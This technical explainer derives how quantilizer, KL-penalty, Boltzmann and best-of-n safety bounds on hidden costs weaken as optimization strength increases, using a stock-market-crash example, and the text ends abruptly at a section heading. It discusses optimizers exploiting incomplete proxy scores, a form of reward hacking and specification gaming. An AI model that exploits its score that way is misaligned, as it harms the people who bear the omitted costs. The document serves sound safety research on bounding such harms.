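# How quantilizer and KL-based safety bounds weaken as optimization gets stronger

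## Trusted actions, an incomplete score and an unknown cost

Quantilizers and KL-regularized policies are two designs for AI systems meant to raise a score without maximizing it. The designers know that the score leaves things out, and they have a source of behaviour that they trust more than the score, such as a model of what people do in the same job. Each design starts from that behaviour and moves a limited distance away from it, which lets the designers calculate an upper limit on the harm that the score omits. This limit loosens as the system optimizes harder, and how fast it loosens determines how much optimization these designs can safely allow.

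Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the quantilizer on the LessWrong forum and then in a 2016 paper at an AI ethics workshop. LessWrong's topic page *Quantilization* lists a first post from September 2015. Her motivating example is a system that has to make money on the stock market. MIRI's announcement *New paper* describes a pure profit maximizer that has no regard for whether it accidentally crashes the market.

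The base distribution, γ, assigns a probability to every action the trader could take. It is the trusted part, and might match how often a human trader would make each trade. The proxy utility, U, is the score, here the expected profit. The unknown cost, c, is whatever harm the profit figure omits, here the damage from a crash. The designers care about U − c, but nobody can write c down, so they can't subtract it from U.

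The calculation requires only that c is never negative and that its average under γ, written E_γ[c], is small. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) starts from the same two assumptions and scales c so that the average is at most 1. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) justifies the second assumption on the grounds that a good teacher who leaves something out of the explicit instructions has to show it in the demonstrations. For example, human traders seldom crash markets, whether or not anyone told them that crashes are bad.

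Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, points out that nobody knows how to write down a distribution like γ explicitly, and suggests training a generative model on human actions instead. For now, we assume that the designers have γ and that it deserves their trust.

### Two dials

A quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy utility, keeps the best-scoring ones until they account for a fraction q of the probability in γ, and draws one of those at random in proportion to γ. With q = 0.01, the trader behaves like a human having a day in the top 1% by profit. Because q is a fraction of the probability, not of the number of actions, a thousand bizarre trades that people would almost never make take up almost none of that top 1%. Each action above the cut-off has probability γ(a)/q, each action below it has probability zero, and an action that straddles it gets the remaining probability.

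MIRI presents this as a formal version of satisficing, or settling for an action that is good enough. A known problem with ordinary satisficers is that building a maximizer to do the job may well count as good enough. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this, provided that the action is improbable enough under γ.

A Boltzmann policy has no cut-off. It reweights every action by the exponential of its score:

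π(a) = γ(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z

Z is the sum of the weights γ(a) exp(βU(a)) over all actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The inverse temperature β (a term from statistical physics) sets how strongly utility affects an action's weight. At β = ln 10, about 2.303, each extra unit of utility multiplies the weight by ten.

At q = 1 or β = 0, both policies equal γ, and the system imitates. As q shrinks toward zero or β grows without limit, both approach the highest-scoring action in the support of γ, the set of actions to which γ gives nonzero probability. (If several actions tie for the top score, the Boltzmann policy splits between them in proportion to γ.) Neither policy ever takes an action outside the support, because both only reweight γ's probabilities and a probability of zero stays zero. But a model of human behaviour may give nearly every action a tiny probability,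 in which case this restriction excludes very little.

An AI that imitates a human can fail at a task it could otherwise do. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* (jessicata, 2016), a forum post by Taylor under her user name, gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle that a human and an AI can both solve, but that the AI cannot solve the way the human does. If the AI learns to imitate how the human fills in the grid, its grids will usually be wrong. A quantilizer that starts from those imitations will probably fail too, unless it optimizes very hard. For example, if one imitated grid in a million is correct, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces a correct one at most once in ten thousand attempts. Anyone who wants the puzzle solved will be tempted to make q much smaller.

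### Density ratio and KL divergence

Comparing the two dials requires a measure of how far a policy has moved from its base. The density ratio of an action is its probability under the selected policy divided by its probability under γ. If the ratio is 10, the system takes the action ten times as often as the trusted source would.

A hypothetical trader has only three actions: an ordinary trade, an aggressive trade, and an obscure manoeuvre that people make one time in a hundred. The actions have proxy utilities of 0, 1 and 2, in that order. The table compares a quantilizer (q = 0.1) with a Boltzmann policy (β = ln 10).

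| Action | γ | U | Quantilizer: probability | Quantilizer: ratio | Boltzmann: probability | Boltzmann: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trade | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.321 | 0.36 |
| Aggressive trade | 0.09 | 1 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.321 | 3.6 |
| Obscure manoeuvre | 0.01 | 2 | 0.10 | 10 | 0.357 | 35.7 |

The KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compresses a column of ratios into one number. It is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, where the average runs over actions that the selected policy takes:

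KL(π‖γ) = E_π[ln(π(a)/γ(a))]

KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. The quantilizer's ratio is 10 for every action it takes, so its KL divergence is ln 10, or 2.303 nats. The Boltzmann policy's KL divergence is 0.321 × ln 0.357 + 0.321 × ln 3.57 + 0.357 × ln 35.7 = 1.355 nats.

The Boltzmann policy has a smaller KL divergence from γ than the quantilizer does, but it takes the obscure manoeuvre nearly 36 times as often as a human would, compared with 10 times for the quantilizer. Their average proxy utilities are about the same, 1.04 and 1.10. KL divergence averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, so it can stay low even when the ratio for one action is high. If the manoeuvre crashes the market, the Boltzmann policy is more dangerous despite its smaller KL divergence.

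jessicata puts both policies in a single family. Rényi divergence is a measure of the distance between distributions with an adjustable order, α. At α = 1 it equals the KL divergence, and at α = ∞ it equals the logarithm of the largest density ratio. A system that maximizes its score minus a penalty on the α = 1 version ends up with a Boltzmann policy. Penalize the α = ∞ version and the result is a quantilizer.

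The largest ratio can also be used to compare policies of any kind. Its reciprocal is the effective quantile fraction. For the Boltzmann policy in the table, this is 1/35.7, or 0.028, so the policy's worst-case risk is the same as that of a quantilizer that samples from the top 2.8%.

### The KL penalty in practice

Quantilizers have mostly not been built, and LessWrong describes them as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. KL penalties, however, are routine in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training language models. Developers collect human judgements about which of two responses is better, fit a reward model to predict those judgements, and then train the language model to raise the predicted reward while a penalty keeps it close to the model they started with. Here an action is a whole response, γ is the starting model and U is the learned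 reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that the learned reward always contains some error because it comes from data. The KL penalty is the usual precaution against that error.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, states the link to the Boltzmann policy. Among all policies, the Boltzmann policy with inverse temperature β is the exact maximizer of

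E_π[U] − KL(π‖γ)/β

To prove this, let π_β be the Boltzmann policy. By definition, ln(π_β(a)/γ(a)) = βU(a) − ln Z, so the objective for any policy π equals (ln Z − KL(π‖π_β))/β. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π_β is the best policy, though training only approximates it.

Developers can also cap the divergence at a KL budget K and maximize the score within that limit. The solution has the same exponential form, with β set to the value that uses up the budget. Mroueh also covers best-of-n sampling, which needs no further training. The system draws n responses from γ and keeps the one with the highest proxy utility, so n sets the strength of optimization.

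Here β multiplies the utility, as it does in Mroueh's paper, so a larger β means stronger optimization. Many other papers write the objective as E_π[U] − β·KL, where β is the penalty coefficient and a larger β means weaker optimization. *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book's course mentions this convention. A coefficient of 0.1 in those papers corresponds to an inverse temperature of β = 10 here. Taylor's post uses a third notation, with γ as the penalty coefficient.

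Training with a weak KL penalty is close to pure reward maximization. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that at low regularization strength the target distribution itself tends to concentrate on a single high-reward region, so a better training algorithm would only reach that region more reliably.

### From the ratio to the harm

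Every limit on the unknown cost begins with the same piece of algebra. The expected cost of a policy is the sum of π(a)c(a) over the actions. Multiply and divide each term by γ(a), and the sum becomes

E_π[c] = E_γ[(π(a)/γ(a)) × c(a)]

Statisticians call this a change of measure. The left side is the harm from a system that nobody has run yet. The right side is an average over trusted behaviour. The designers can in principle compute the ratio inside that average, but all they know about c is that its average over trusted behaviour is small.

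Suppose that the obscure manoeuvre in the table costs 100 and the other trades cost nothing. The average cost under γ is then 0.01 × 100 = 1. The quantilizer raises it to 10, and the Boltzmann policy to 35.7. This is the worst arrangement for the Boltzmann policy because all of the cost falls where its ratio is largest. Since c is unknown, a valid limit has to allow for this case. The quantilizer's ratio never exceeds 1/q, so its expected cost is at most 1/q times the base's. A KL divergence caps only the average logarithm of the ratio, and deriving a limit on cost from it takes further steps.

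The identity holds only if every action the policy takes lies in the support of γ. Carey shows that if a strategy gives any probability to an action that never appears in the demonstrations, some cost function with a small average under the demonstrations makes the strategy's performance arbitrarily bad. When actions vary continuously, like a price or a steering angle, any single action has probability zero under a smooth γ. A system that picks a single best action therefore has no guarantee of this kind, even if the score it maximizes includes a bonus for imitation. Quantilizers and Boltzmann policies avoid this problem because they randomize.

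The assumption that cost is non-negative also matters here. If c could be negative, its average under γ might be small only because enormous harms and enormous unscored benefits cancel out, and reweighting could remove the benefits but keep the harms. Carey proves that when the omitted part of value is unbounded both above and below, pure imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee.

### Two ways for a limit to fail

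A limit on expected cost is vacuous when it is no lower than the worst possible cost. In the three-action example, the worst cost is 100 and the average cost under γ is 1, so the quantilizer's limit is 1/q, which reaches 100 at q = 0.01. At that value of q or below, the limit excludes nothing, because the system's owner already knew that no trade could cost more than 100.

The limit may exceed the harm that the owner will tolerate long before it becomes vacuous. At q = 0.1 the limit is 10, which is a real restriction but doesn't help a firm that can survive an expected loss of only 5. The point of vacuity follows from the mathematics, but someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable, and for a serious disaster that level will be far below the worst case. If the cost has no maximum, no finite limit is vacuous, and the only remaining test is whether the limit is tolerable. Even when the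 limit fails one of these tests, there may be no harm at all, because the limit covers the worst cost function that fits the assumptions and the actual one may be mild.

### A one-in-a-million crash

A numerical example makes the limits comparable. Suppose that the base distribution γ crashes the market with probability p = 10^-6, or one decision in a million. This figure is an assumption and is not based on market data. Let the cost c be 1 for any action that causes the crash and 0 for any other action. A policy's expected cost is then its probability of causing the crash, which is p for γ, and the worst possible cost is 1. Multiplying these costs by the damage from a crash converts them to money.

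A quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes each action in its top 1% exactly 100 times as often as the base distribution does (assuming the cut-off splits no action), so its KL divergence from the base is ln 100, or about 4.605 nats. A Boltzmann policy or a trained language model can have the same KL divergence with very different probability ratios across actions. The quantilizer ranks actions by profit, so if causing the crash loses money, that action falls below the cut-off and its probability drops to zero. If causing the crash is very profitable, for instance through earlier bets on falling prices, the action is in the top 1% and its probability rises 100-fold, to once in ten thousand decisions.

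## The quantilizer bound and its growth as one over q

That 100-fold rise is the worst that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can do, and the same limit covers every other hidden cost. Let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer takes action a, and let k be the average cost under the base distribution, E_γ[c]. The proof takes three lines:

1. Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action a.
2. Q(a)c(a) ≤ γ(a)c(a)/q, because c(a) is never negative.
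3. Summing over all actions gives E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q = k/q.

The first line holds by construction for every action above or below the cut-off. Carey, who credits the theorem to Taylor, also checks that the action straddling the cut-off receives a leftover probability of at most γ(a)/q.

The proof doesn't depend on the proxy utility, so a badly designed one may make the quantilizer useless but can't raise the expected cost above k/q.

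Lowering this bound requires knowing more about c. If every action in the top q fraction has cost k/q and every other action has cost zero, the average cost under γ is q × k/q = k, as the designers assumed. The quantilizer takes only top actions, so its cost is always k/q.

The actual cost depends on where the harm lies in the ranking. If a share s of the base's expected cost comes from the top q fraction, the quantilizer's expected cost is exactly s × k/q (again assuming that the cut-off splits no action). When harm is unrelated to profit, s equals q and the expected cost stays at k however small q becomes. When only unprofitable trades do harm, s is zero. When all the harm comes from the top q fraction, s is one and the expected cost reaches the full k/q. Designers have good reason to worry about this last case, because an incomplete score can reward the actions whose damage it omits.

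### Optimality

Taylor also proved that the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy utility of all policies whose expected cost is at most 1/q times the base's for every non-negative cost function.

To see why, suppose some policy π takes an action a* more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution γ does. Choose a cost function that equals 1/γ(a*) for that action and zero for all others. Its average under γ is 1, but its average under π is π(a*)/γ(a*), which is more than 1/q, so π breaks the guarantee. Every policy that keeps the guarantee must therefore give each action a probability of at most γ(a)/q. The policy with the highest expected utility under that cap is a quantilizer, which gives the best action its full γ(a)/q, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

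Carey states the theorem for any policy on the support of γ. A quantilizer whose q equals the policy's effective quantile fraction has the same worst-case cost and at least as much proxy utility. The Boltzmann policy in the three-action example had an effective quantile fraction of 0.028 and an average utility of 1.04. A quantilizer with q = 0.028 would choose the obscure manoeuvre as often as the Boltzmann policy did, 35.7% of the time, and would choose the aggressive trade the other 64.3%, for an average utility of 1.36.

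The same cap rules out the simpler plan of always making the trade at exactly the 99th percentile of profit. If people make that trade once in a billion decisions, always making it gives a density ratio of a billion, whereas sampling from the whole top 1% gives each trade in that group a ratio of 100.

The theorem assumes that the designer knows only that the cost is non-negative and has a small average under γ. A designer who knows more may be able to do better than the quantilizer. The theorem also requires the limit on expected cost to hold for every conceivable cost function, which is strict because some of these functions are far too complicated for any practical system to learn. A weaker requirement would cover only learnable cost functions, and it would suggest a training method in which one model searches for damaging cost functions while another learns to keep their cost low.

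### Where the limit becomes vacuous

Suppose that no action has a cost above C. The limit k/q becomes vacuous at q = k/C, where it equals C. For a disaster such as the market crash, C is 1 and k is the base probability p, so the limit becomes vacuous at q = p. The top fraction is then no bigger than the disaster's share of the base distribution, so if the disastrous actions have the highest scores, they fill the top fraction and the quantilizer always picks one of them.

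The next table follows the market crash with p = 10^-6 from pure imitation down to the vacuous point.

| q | Largest density ratio | KL divergence (nats) | Limit on crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 2.303 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.605 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 6.908 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10^-4 | 10,000 | 9.210 | 1 in 100 |
| 10^-5 | 100,000 | 11.513 | 1 in 10 |
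| 10^-6 | 1,000,000 | 13.816 | 1 (vacuous) |

Each tenfold cut in q adds only 2.303 nats of KL divergence but multiplies the possible crash probability by ten.

An owner who will accept a crash probability of at most τ per decision needs p/q ≤ τ, so the smallest admissible q is p/τ. If the owner tolerates one crash in 10,000 decisions, q can be as low as 0.01, but at one in 100,000 it can go no lower than 0.1. If τ equals p, q must be 1, which allows no optimization. If τ is smaller than p, even a perfect imitation of the base distribution is too dangerous.

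The admissible q is small enough to be useful only if the base distribution does the job well often enough. Suppose that it succeeds with probability s and that the score ranks successes highly. The quantilizer's chance of success is then at most s/q, and its chance of disaster is at most p/q. Both bounds grow at the same rate as q shrinks to s. Below s, the chance of success can't rise further, but the bound on disaster keeps loosening. At q = s that bound is p/s, so a quantilizer is useful to the extent that its base distribution succeeds much more often than it causes disasters. If the base succeeds once in a thousand attempts and crashes the market once in a million, q = 0.001 gives near-certain success with a crash probability of at most one in a thousand. In the Sudoku example, where one imitated grid in a million is correct, reliable success requires q = 10^-6, which makes the bound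 vacuous for any disaster as common as a correct grid.

### When a smaller q lowers the guaranteed value

A tolerance treats the disaster separately from the profit. The designers can instead subtract the worst-case cost from the expected utility, which gives the lowest true value consistent with what they know:

guaranteed value = E_Q[U] − k/q

Suppose utility is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base distribution. The top q fraction then has an average utility of 1 − q/2. Let k = 0.005, which would be the average cost if a crash did 5,000 times as much damage as the best trade earns (10^-6 × 5,000 = 0.005).

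| q | Expected utility | Worst-case cost k/q | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.975 | 0.10 | 0.875 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0005 |

The guaranteed value, 1 − q/2 − k/q, peaks at 0.90 when q = √(2k) = 0.1, where its derivative is zero. Halving q from there adds 0.025 to the expected utility but 0.05 to the worst-case cost. At q = 0.01 the guarantee is no better than that of plain imitation. Below about q = 0.005 it is negative, so if doing nothing is worth zero, an owner who cares about the guarantee would do better to leave the system off.

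In this example, the limit on cost still becomes vacuous, meaning it excludes nothing, at q = 10^-6. By this measure, sharper selection therefore becomes worse than imitation at q = 10^-2, which is ten thousand times larger.

A square root also appears in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which analyses a different problem, in which the agent observes a false reward in some "corrupt" states. In the worst case, a corrupt state's observed reward is high but its true reward is zero. The agent picks at random among states whose observed reward exceeds a cut-off, and the best cut-off is one minus the square root of the share of states that are corrupt. If 1% of states are corrupt, the cut-off is 0.9. If observed rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the agent chooses from the top 10% of states, of which at most a tenth can be corrupt. Its average true reward is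 therefore at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The best q depends on how much utility there is to gain. If all actions score the same, deviating from the base distribution gains nothing, so q = 1 is best. If utility is uniformly distributed, q = 1 is also best whenever k is 0.5 or more. Letting q go to zero is worthwhile only if expected utility rises faster than a constant divided by q, which almost never happens. A quantilizer's expected utility equals the top q fraction's contribution to the base distribution's average utility, divided by q. If that average is finite, the contribution shrinks to zero along with q. The cost k in the numerator of k/q stays fixed, so k/q eventually exceeds the expected utility.

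The bound on expected damage may not overtake the profits until q is very small, however. Suppose that profits are very unequal, so that the probability of a profit above x is 1/x² for every x above 1. The top q fraction then has an average profit of 2/√q, and the guaranteed value is highest at q = k². With k = 0.005, this q is 0.000025, or the top 1 in 40,000 actions, and the guaranteed value is 200, compared with about 2 for imitation. But the crash probability at that q could be as high as 4%. The guaranteed value is still highest there because the very large profits outweigh the expected damage. An owner who couldn't survive a crash would need the separate tolerance τ.

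### Benefits that the score omits

So far the cost has been non-negative, which means the score may overstate how good an action is but never understates it. Carey works out what happens when this assumption fails.

Start with a mild failure. Actions may have benefits that the score omits, but no such benefit exceeds B. The cost c can now be as low as −B, so c + B is never negative and the original theorem applies to it. The average of c + B under γ is at most k + B. Dividing by q and then subtracting B gives the corrected limit:

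E_Q[c] ≤ k/q + B(1 − q)/q

The extra term covers cases where benefits below the cut-off mask harm above it. In the uniform example with q = 0.1, hidden benefits of up to B = 0.1 raise the worst-case cost from 0.05 to 0.95, and the guaranteed value falls from 0.90 to zero. The best q becomes √(2(k + B)), or about 0.46, which guarantees a value of 0.64.

The correction matters much more when disasters are rare, because k, the average cost of ordinary behaviour, is then tiny. If a crash has a cost of 1, k is 10^-6, and hidden benefits can be worth up to B = 0.001, then at q = 0.01 the limit on the net hidden cost rises from 0.0001 to about 0.1. The original limit remains roughly correct only if B is small compared with k, which is a much stricter condition than being small compared with the cost of the disaster.

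The designers can avoid part of this problem if they know something about the crash itself, not only the net total of everything unscored. A crash probability is never negative, so the limit p/q still holds whatever other benefits exist. The quantilizer may still lose those benefits. If the designers count every shortfall as a cost and ignore offsetting benefits, the average cost under γ may no longer be small, because everyday actions can have large remote consequences, good and bad, that roughly cancel out. MIRI lists this as a known weakness of the quantilizer, which behaves poorly when "ordinary" actions under γ tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

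Carey also considers the case where hidden losses can't exceed some amount L but hidden benefits have no upper limit. Here an intermediate q is never the best choice. A plain optimizer guarantees the maximum utility minus L, and imitation guarantees the base's average utility minus k. A quantilizer with q below 1 drops all the actions under its cut-off, and an enormous hidden benefit on those actions could keep the base's average hidden loss within k even if every action above the cut-off loses L. The quantilizer can therefore lose as much as the optimizer, but its average utility is lower. In the uniform example, imitation guarantees 0.495, the optimizer guarantees 1 − L, and a 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only 0.95 − L. Optimization is best if L is below 0.505, and imitation is best if L is larger.

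The three-action trader shows why only imitation keeps a guarantee when neither losses nor benefits have a limit. People make the ordinary trade 90% of the time and the aggressive trade 9% of the time. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer never makes the ordinary trade and makes the aggressive trade 90% of the time. If the ordinary trade has a hidden benefit of x and the aggressive trade has a hidden loss of 10x, these cancel under the base distribution, since 0.9 × x = 0.09 × 10x. The quantilizer's expected hidden loss is 9x, and x can be arbitrarily large.

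Non-negative cost is a more reasonable approximation when the task is narrow and its score captures nearly all the good the system could do. It is hard to argue that unscored benefits are negligible for a system with broad freedom to act in the world.

### Average error instead of one-sided cost

The designers can drop the assumption about signs if they know how large the score's errors are. Let V be the true value of an action, and suppose that the average of |U − V| under γ is at most ε. An absolute error is never negative, so the three-line proof applies to it directly, and

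E_Q[V] ≥ E_Q[U] − ε/q

This version allows the score to be too high for some actions and too low for others, but errors no longer cancel, so an unscored benefit adds to ε just as an unscored harm does. The quantilizer is still the optimal policy, because in the worst case no action is better than its score. Underrating an action would use up part of the error allowance and only help the designers.

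The bound grows more slowly if the assumption is about squared error. If the root-mean-square error under γ is σ, the average squared error in the top q fraction is at most σ²/q, so the average absolute error there is at most σ/√q. At q = 0.01 this bound multiplies σ by 10, while the earlier bound multiplies ε by 100. The slower growth doesn't help with rare disasters. A crash with probability 10^-6 and an error of 5,000 contributes 0.005 to the average error but 5 to the root-mean-square error, and 5/√q stays above 0.005/q until q falls to 10^-6, where both bounds reach 5,000 and are vacuous.

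### Cutting off the very top

If the highest scores are the most suspicious, it seems natural to discard them too. A LessWrong user asked in 2023 why quantilizers don't do this.

Under the theorem's assumptions, removing the highest-scoring actions lowers the average score without improving the guarantee. Suppose a system removes the top 1% of actions and samples from the remaining 9% of the top tenth. It now takes each of those actions 1/0.09 = 11.1 times as often as the base distribution does, so the bound on expected harm rises from 10k to 11.1k. With uniform utility, the average score falls from 0.95 to 0.945. The system could keep the factor at 10 by extending the band downward, but the average score would then fall to 0.94 and the bound would still be 10k. The assumptions leave open where the harm lies, so it could just as well be in the band the system keeps.

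Cutting off the top helps when the designers know that the score's errors get worse toward the top. If all the harm were in the top 1%, removing that slice would remove it. A designer who knew the full distributions of the true values and the errors could calculate the single best percentile, with no need to randomize. But small mistakes about those distributions can greatly change the answer, and designers use a quantilizer to avoid this sort of dependence.

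Another variant samples from all actions that score within a set margin of the maximum utility, such as 10%, instead of from the top fraction of probability. The guarantee no longer holds, because those actions may have very little probability under the base distribution. In the three-action example, only the obscure manoeuvre scores high enough, so the system would take it every time, 100 times as often as people do.

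### Best-of-n as a near relative

Best-of-n sampling can return an action only if it appears among the n draws from the base distribution. This happens with probability at most nγ(a), so no density ratio exceeds n. The cost bound also follows without this ratio, because the chosen action's cost is at most the total cost of all n draws, which is nk in expectation. The expected cost of best-of-n is therefore at most n times that of the base distribution, the same bound as for a quantilizer with q = 1/n.

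By the optimality theorem, the quantilizer should score at least as high as best-of-100 for the same guarantee. If utility is uniformly distributed, a 0.01-quantilizer averages 0.995, while best-of-100 averages 0.990 because about 37% of the time none of its 100 draws lands in the top 1%.

In the worst case, the probability of the market crash is exactly the chance that at least one of the n draws would cause it, 1 − (1 − p)^n. At n = 100, this is almost exactly one in ten thousand, the same as the simple limit np. At n = 1,000,000, the simple limit is 1, which rules nothing out, but the exact probability is about 63%.

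The same argument about total cost shows how to build a quantilizer from samples. The quantilizer draws N actions from γ, ranks them by utility, and picks one at random from the best m. Its expected cost is at most the expected total cost of all the draws divided by m, or kN/m. Choosing from the best 10 of 1,000 gives the same factor of 100 as an exact 0.01-quantilizer, with no extra term for sampling error. If utility is uniform on [0, 1], the chosen action's average score is 0.9945. The method needs at least 1/q draws, so a very small q requires many samples. The argument also depends on the actions being drawn from γ, so it does not bound the expected cost of a system that saves computation by searching for high-scoring actions instead.

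Practical work on language models treats n as something to tune. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by win rate, the chance that a judge prefers the system's response to one drawn from the starting model. They assume that the learned reward usually agrees with the judge about pairs of responses from that model. Under this assumption, best-of-n is optimal when n is well chosen, but too large an n still makes it pick responses that score well because of errors in the reward. They propose a variant that penalizes a policy to the extent that its probabilities exceed a chosen multiple M of the starting model's. A policy with no such excess has a largest density ratio of at most M, so the penalty is a soft form of the quantilizer's cap. They prove that the variant's win-rate guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.

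A guarantee on win rate can't replace a limit on c, because a catastrophic response and a slightly clumsy one each lose a single comparison. Sriraman and Block show that a small error in pairwise comparisons doesn't ensure a high expected true reward. They also argue that a strict cap on density ratios is unrealistic for the policies developers want to match, because modern language models write such long responses. A much better model may produce a particular long answer vastly more often than the starting model does, and a quantilizer with a moderate q can't raise the answer's probability that much.

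*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) connects best-of-n to the Boltzmann policy. Soft best-of-n also draws n actions, but it chooses among them at random with weights exp(βU). The formula for the resulting distribution divides the chosen action's weight by the average weight of all n draws. That average includes the chosen action, so it is at least 1/n of that action's weight, and the density ratio is again at most n for any β. As n grows, the distribution approaches the Boltzmann policy. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence of the Boltzmann policy from soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(β/2)/n, where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. At β = 10, bringing this limit down to one nat takes about 5,500 draws. The limit of n on the density ratio rises with every added draw, and this argument gives no limit for the exact Boltzmann policy, which is not defined by a number of draws.

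## How inverse temperature concentrates a Boltzmann policy

The exact Boltzmann policy has a limit of its own whenever the score has a maximum. Under this policy, an action's density ratio is exp(βU(a))/Z(β), where Z(β) is the average of exp(βU) under the base distribution. The ratio rises with the score, so it is largest for the best-scoring action, where it equals exp(βU_max)/Z(β). The reciprocal of that number is the effective quantile fraction:

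q_eff(β) = Z(β)/exp(βU_max) = E_γ[exp(−β(U_max − U))]

The three-line proof for the quantilizer needed only a cap on the density ratio, so it works here with q_eff in place of q:

E_π[c] ≤ k/q_eff(β)

The average in the formula measures how much of the base distribution is near the maximum score, with lower-scoring actions given less weight. An action with the maximum score contributes its full base probability, one that falls short by 1/β contributes 37% of it, and one that falls short by 5/β contributes less than 1%. In the three-action example, where β was ln 10, the average is 0.01 + 0.09/10 + 0.90/100 = 0.028, as before.

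Two rough limits on the ratio of an action's policy probability to its base probability require little information about the score. If all scores lie within a range R, every action's exponential weight is at least exp(−βR) times the largest weight, so the ratio is at most exp(βR). If the highest-scoring actions have a combined base probability of m, they all have the largest weight, so the ratio is at most 1/m for any β. The first limit weakens quickly as β grows. For scores between 0 and 1, it is 148 at β = 5 and about 22,000 at β = 10. At β = 13.8, the resulting bound on the probability of the market crash reaches 1 and no longer rules anything out.

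### Base probability near the top

Most score distributions do better than this worst case. If utility is uniform between 0 and 1, the average is (1 − e^(−β))/β, which is almost exactly 1/β once β reaches about 10. A Boltzmann policy with β = 100 then has the same limit as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

At that limit, however, the Boltzmann policy has a lower average utility than the quantilizer, about 1 − 1/β, or 0.99, compared with 0.995. With an average base cost of k = 0.005, its guaranteed value is 1 − 1/β − kβ, which peaks at about 0.86 when β is 14, compared with the quantilizer's peak of 0.90.

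More generally, suppose that the share of the base within δ of the maximum score is Aδ^s for small δ. Averaging exp(−βδ) over this distribution gives

q_eff(β) ≈ A Γ(s + 1) β^(−s)

Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(s + 1) equals s factorial when s is a whole number. The uniform case has A = 1 and s = 1. A tenfold increase in β divides the fraction by 10^s, so the limit loosens very fast when s is large.

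A large s arises when a high score requires many things to go well at once. Suppose a score is the average of ten independent marks, each uniform between 0 and 1. Each mark is above 0.9 a tenth of the time, but an average above 0.9 is extremely rare. The next table compares this score with three others that also run from 0 to 1. Its last column gives the β at which the limit k/q_eff becomes vacuous for the market crash.

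| Score under the base distribution | q_eff at β = 10 | q_eff at β = 100 | Vacuous at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of actions tie at 1, the rest uniform | 0.109 | 0.020 | never |
| Uniform | 0.10 | 0.010 | β = 1,000,000 |
| Lower of two uniform marks | 0.020 | 0.0002 | β ≈ 1,400 |
| Average of ten uniform marks | 0.010 | 10^−10 | β ≈ 39 |

The same β therefore gives very different levels of safety for different scores, even when the scores have the same range. A developer who copies a penalty coefficient from one project to another can't assume that the level of safety will carry over. The first row suggests capping the score at a level that 1% of ordinary behaviour reaches. The crash probability then can't exceed one in ten thousand, however large β becomes.

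The limit in the last row is much too loose, because the best-scoring actions are so rare that the policy seldom takes them. Someone who knows the distribution of scores can calculate the worst case exactly. The crash is most likely if it occupies the top-scoring one-millionth of the base distribution, so its worst-case probability is the probability the Boltzmann policy assigns to that slice. For the average of ten marks, this is about 2% at β = 39, where the simple limit is already vacuous, and about 70% at β = 100. For the uniform score at β = 1,000,000, it is 63%, the same as for best-of-n with a million draws.

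### Scores with no maximum

If utility is Gaussian under the base distribution, it has no maximum, so for every β above zero the ratio exp(βU)/Z grows without limit as U increases. This makes q_eff zero, so there is no quantilizer-style bound.

The policy changes gently when the scores U are Gaussian. Multiplying their density by exp(βU) gives another Gaussian, with the mean raised by βσ² and the standard deviation σ unchanged. With σ = 1 and β = 1, the average score rises by one standard deviation. An action scoring five standard deviations above the old mean becomes exp(4.5), or about 90, times as likely, and one scoring ten above becomes about 13,000 times as likely.

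The exact worst case is still finite for an event like the market crash. The top one-millionth of a Gaussian starts 4.75 standard deviations above its mean. The policy assigns this slice a probability of about 1 in 11,000 at βσ = 1, about 1 in 340 at βσ = 2, and one half at βσ = 4.75. This calculation relies on the far tail of the score, the part designers know least about. Tails heavier than the Gaussian's make the worst case worse, and they can make Z infinite, which leaves the policy undefined.

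An average of the density ratio can be finite even when its maximum is not. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses an average called coverage, which is the expected density ratio of the actions the policy takes. For a Gaussian score, coverage equals exp(β²σ²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the crash probability is at most √(p × coverage). This bound is 0.16% at βσ = 1 and becomes vacuous at βσ = 3.7. It is weaker than the exact calculation, but it requires only one number about the policy.

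Aminian and colleagues also use a measure of reward error that depends on β. At β = 0 it is the mean squared error under the base distribution, and as β goes to infinity it approaches the largest squared error anywhere. A reward model's average accuracy on ordinary responses therefore matters less as β increases.

### The growth of KL divergence

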